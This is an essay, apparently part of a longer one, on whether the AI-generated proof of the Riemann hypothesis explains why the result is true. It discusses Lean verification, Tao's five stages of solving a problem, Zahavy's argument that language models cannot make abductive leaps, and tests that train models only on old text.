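Language models can guess. None of the 650 ideas that Claude first tried on the Riemann hypothesis came from measurements. Deutsch accepts that people make guesses by changing and combining ideas they already have, so a model that learned from human text can still be guessing in the same sense.

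Models can also criticise their guesses, at least in part. Claude's subagents reviewed one another's arguments, and Lean rejects any invalid step. But these checks mostly test whether an argument is correct. Deutsch also wants criticism to reject accounts that are correct but arbitrary, which a proof checker does not do.

The premise about explanation causes the most trouble for the Riemann proof. The compact version by Sernau's team proves the same theorems, so nearly all of the original text was unnecessary. Alpöge seems to agree, since Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he bets most of it is unnecessary. Alpöge also admitted that the 250,000-page figure, which Marcus and others had repeated, was a joke. The written version has about 60,000 pages.

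### What mathematicians have understood so far

Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps.

The estimate shows that, over certain long stretches of numbers, the error in a weighted count of the primes never rises much above x^(1/2). This bounds the error only from above, which is enough.

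Each zero of the zeta function makes the error swing up and down. A zero with real part 0.6 would cause swings of about x^0.6, ignoring constant factors. At x = 10^20 that is 10^12, a hundred times the limit of about 10^10. Such a zero therefore can't exist, and neither can any other zero with a real part above 1/2. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the line where the real part is 1/2, so none lies to the left of that line either.

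The estimate is where the difficulty lies. It uses the chains of theta lifts that Claude proposed, along with several other advanced tools from number theory. The readable accounts that mathematicians have produced so far tend to stop there:

- Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not fully prove any of them.
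- Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, published a short derivation on December 2. It needs only an average of a prime sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz puts the remaining estimate in a simpler form but states that the paper does not derive the bound it needs.
- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps it takes on trust, according to McBurnett.

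By early December, mathematicians could explain why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but they had no comparable explanation of why the estimate is true, and they were keen to have one. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

### Tao's five stages

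Tao argued in August 2026 that solving a problem involves five stages, of which mathematicians had only ever made the first an explicit goal. The Riemann proof has moved through them very unevenly:

| Stage | What it requires | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Took about six weeks |
| Verification | Someone confirms that it is correct | Took about a day |
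| Exposition | Readers can follow it | Partly done |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians absorb it and use it | Just beginning |
| Canonicalization | It enters textbooks in its natural form | Not begun |

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. In this stage, mathematicians give a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof" and connect it to related results. He points out that AI depends on this work too, because models learn from the textbooks and theories that mathematicians have refined over centuries.

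Models have a mixed record on exposition. Tao finds that they often explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. He also worries that proofs that read too smoothly can hide which steps are difficult. When a human author struggles with a step, the paper usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down.

Still, current systems can write clear proofs. In the second round of First Proof, experts judged the correctness and exposition of solutions from models that were public by May 28. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. But those proofs were presumably far shorter than the Riemann proof.

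If models take over generation and verification, people will have to do more of the later stages, which have traditionally earned less credit. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems.

### Is the explanation missing, or only the write-up?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a solution needs both, so a machine-checked proof that nobody understands is an answer but not yet a solution.

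An argument written for people to understand can also be wrong. Alessandro Masullo wrote a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis for human readers. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The draft therefore doesn't prove the hypothesis.

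Some mathematicians objected to the release of a proof its author didn't fully understand, and Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He argues that a proof once required its author to understand it but no longer does, and that discarding this one would have helped nobody. A reader of his blog added that no single person understands the entire proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted long ago. The comparison is only partly fair, because people understood each part of that proof when they wrote it.

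An answer without an explanation can also be very useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands the new proof.

The proof may lack only a readable exposition, in which case the reasons are already in the Lean code and someone has to write them up. But if it lacks an explanation, even a perfect write-up would leave readers with a long series of valid steps and no idea why they work.

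The analysis of the zeros seems to have been hard to follow because of how it was written, since people produced readable versions within days. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from the proof's breadth. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used automatic sorting to estimate that the proof draws on the equivalent of 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the four other proofs he compared. He is not a mathematician and warns that the sorting is rough. Few people know that many fields well, but if specialists can each explain their own part, good writing could bring the parts together.

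Good writing may not be enough to make the hard estimate understandable. McBurnett reports that Alpöge himself thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts and can use the proof to look for them. Zador suggests that a theory feels like understanding when it is small enough to run in your head. But a longer proof can be easier to read. Sernau's team also published a readable edition of the Lean proof, which at about 300,000 lines is four times as long as the compact one. A short explanation may not exist, since logicians have shown that some simple statements have only extremely long proofs, and nobody knows yet whether the estimate is one of them.

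### The argument that models cannot make the leap

A sceptic might reply that models leave explanations out because they can't form the new ideas that explanations require. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, makes this argument with a distinction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Rain wets the street, and it rained, so the street is wet.
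- **Induction** gets a rule from cases. The street was wet each time it rained, so rain wets streets.
- **Abduction** guesses what would explain a result. The street is wet, and rain would explain that, so perhaps it rained.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. But he argues that they are structurally incapable of the abduction that produces new scientific principles. He gives Einstein's general theory of relativity as an example of such abduction.

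When Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known exception was Mercury, whose orbit turned faster than the theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Many astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by following up an unexplained motion of Uranus.

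A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would therefore have found almost nothing to correct, and adding a planet would have been a much simpler fix than rebuilding the theory of space and time. Einstein could not have deduced his new principles either, because his theory's deductions started from them. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a leap, which he made by imagining physical situations. Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity, and later called this his happiest thought. Zahavy thinks a model would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to have such a thought.

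*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, explains that a model can pass every available test of fit and still have the wrong mechanism. For example, a model with a hidden planet of the right mass and orbit could have matched Mercury's motion, but it would not have explained how the Sun bends starlight.

But this shows only that fitting data can't determine which theory is right. A language model can learn by predicting text and then use what it has learned for something else, just as Einstein developed general relativity with a brain shaped by selection for survival and reproduction.

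A model that criticises its own conjectures can also look for problems other than bad predictions. Zahavy agrees that a model could detect the conflict between the constant speed of light in electromagnetism and Newton's absolute time. It could also compare how hard theories are to vary. Anyone proposing the planet Vulcan could adjust its mass and orbit to fit Mercury's motion, but Einstein's equations accounted for that motion with nothing to adjust.

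The leap also probably does not require physical experience, since Einstein could put the key observation into words when he said that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Some of Zahavy's evidence is also out of date, such as 2024 studies in which models struggled to work out the rules of basic arithmetic.

These replies show that Zahavy has not proved the leap impossible, but they do not show that a model has made it. The Riemann proof does not settle whether one has because, according to Zador, it needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell.

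Gangloff thinks Zahavy is wrong to treat the leap as a single ability. New mathematical concepts have come from at least four sources:

- **Studying a practice.** Alan Turing turned a clerk following a rulebook into the idea of a computing machine.
- **Borrowing from science.** Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to classify abstract systems.
- **Solving a stubborn problem.** Évariste Galois introduced groups to explain why some equations have no solution by standard formulas.
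- **Connecting distant fields.** The value comes from a link between subjects that seemed unrelated.

Gangloff expects that skill at one of these won't carry over to the others, so a model's success at connecting fields would be little evidence that it could do what Turing did. He points out that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for kinds of objects that people have already named. A program can score proposed definitions by how many theorems follow from them, but someone first has to see, as Turing did, that a clerk's routine is worth defining.

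This argument fits AlphaEvolve well. It is less convincing for a reasoning model that writes mathematics freely, because that model can define any kind of object. It is unclear whether the model would recognise a definition worth keeping, which is hard for people too.

### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of the claim, which is to train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, the theory could not have come from its training data.

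In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so a model with a 1911 cut-off could learn it from its training text. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly derive general relativity once it had Einstein's assumptions. Testing whether a model could come up with those assumptions itself, the leap he has in mind, would require training text that stops before 1907.

Researchers have started to build models of this kind. A team at the University of Zurich made Ranke-4B for historical research, with versions whose training text ends at various dates from 1913 onward. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test with a small model trained on text from before 1900. When he described the results of famous later experiments to it,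 it sometimes generated statements that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region. Hla considered these answers glimpses of the right idea rather than theories, and thought the model was too small to reason well.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is hard. Libraries misdate books, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction. Despite filtering, an early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Developers may also use a current model to write or grade training examples, which can pass on modern ideas. The prompt can help even a model that has no later knowledge. Someone who asks about Mercury's orbit and falling people together has already chosen the clues that turned out to matter.

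The other problem is that there is little old text to train on. Talkie learned from about 260 billion tokens, while Qwen3, an ordinary model family from 2025, learned from about 36 trillion, nearly 140 times as many. If Talkie fails, it may therefore be only because it is weak in general. A fair test would first check that the model can solve ordinary physics problems of its period. It would also use several discoveries instead of one, and count the wrong theories the model proposed as well as the right ones.

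### Signs that a result explains something

While such tests remain inconclusive, how people use a result gives some evidence of whether it explains anything. Deutsch says good explanations have "reach", meaning they solve problems beyond the ones people created them for. Two other signs are that people can reuse the central idea and can tell from it where it stops working.

Claude's August 2026 result, that at least 67.2 percent of the important zeros lie on Riemann's line, does well by these standards. Its central argument is short. In the version by Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, a set of zeros produces a list of numbers. The squares of those numbers add up to at least 1 for every unrepeated zero on the line, plus 2 for every other zero. Known facts about how the zeros are spaced limit the total to about 1.33 per zero. If p is the share of zeros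 that are unrepeated and on the line, then

p + 2(1 − p) ≤ 1.33

which means that p is at least 0.67.

Ye shows that both main tools date from 2000. That spring, Enrico Bombieri was lecturing on one of them at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu were finishing a paper that contained the other. Anyone who combined the two could have proved the theorem 26 years before Claude did.

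| Sign | The result on two-thirds of the zeros | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Others can reuse the idea | Yes. Lamzouri and Ye found new proofs, and a later paper raised the bound | Partly. The company Axiom has extended the method |
| It solves problems it was not built for | To some extent. Lamzouri also proved a further result about primes | Not clearly. The extension is to a close relative of the hypothesis |
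| It shows where it stops working | Yes | Not yet |

*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites the later paper, by Knausgård, for a bound of 67.35 percent, a small gain. Getting a higher bound from the inequality requires lowering the 1.33 or showing that the other zeros contribute more than 2 each.

Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof covers whole families of number systems, although it still assumes three published theorems. It appeared within ten days, before anyone had published a complete, readable account of the original. Reuse was once good evidence that people understood an idea, but it is weaker evidence now that AI systems can also adapt methods. Knowing where the method stops working would be better evidence. To learn that, mathematicians need to find out which parts of the hard estimate are essential and which result from how Alpöge and Claude happened to find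 it.
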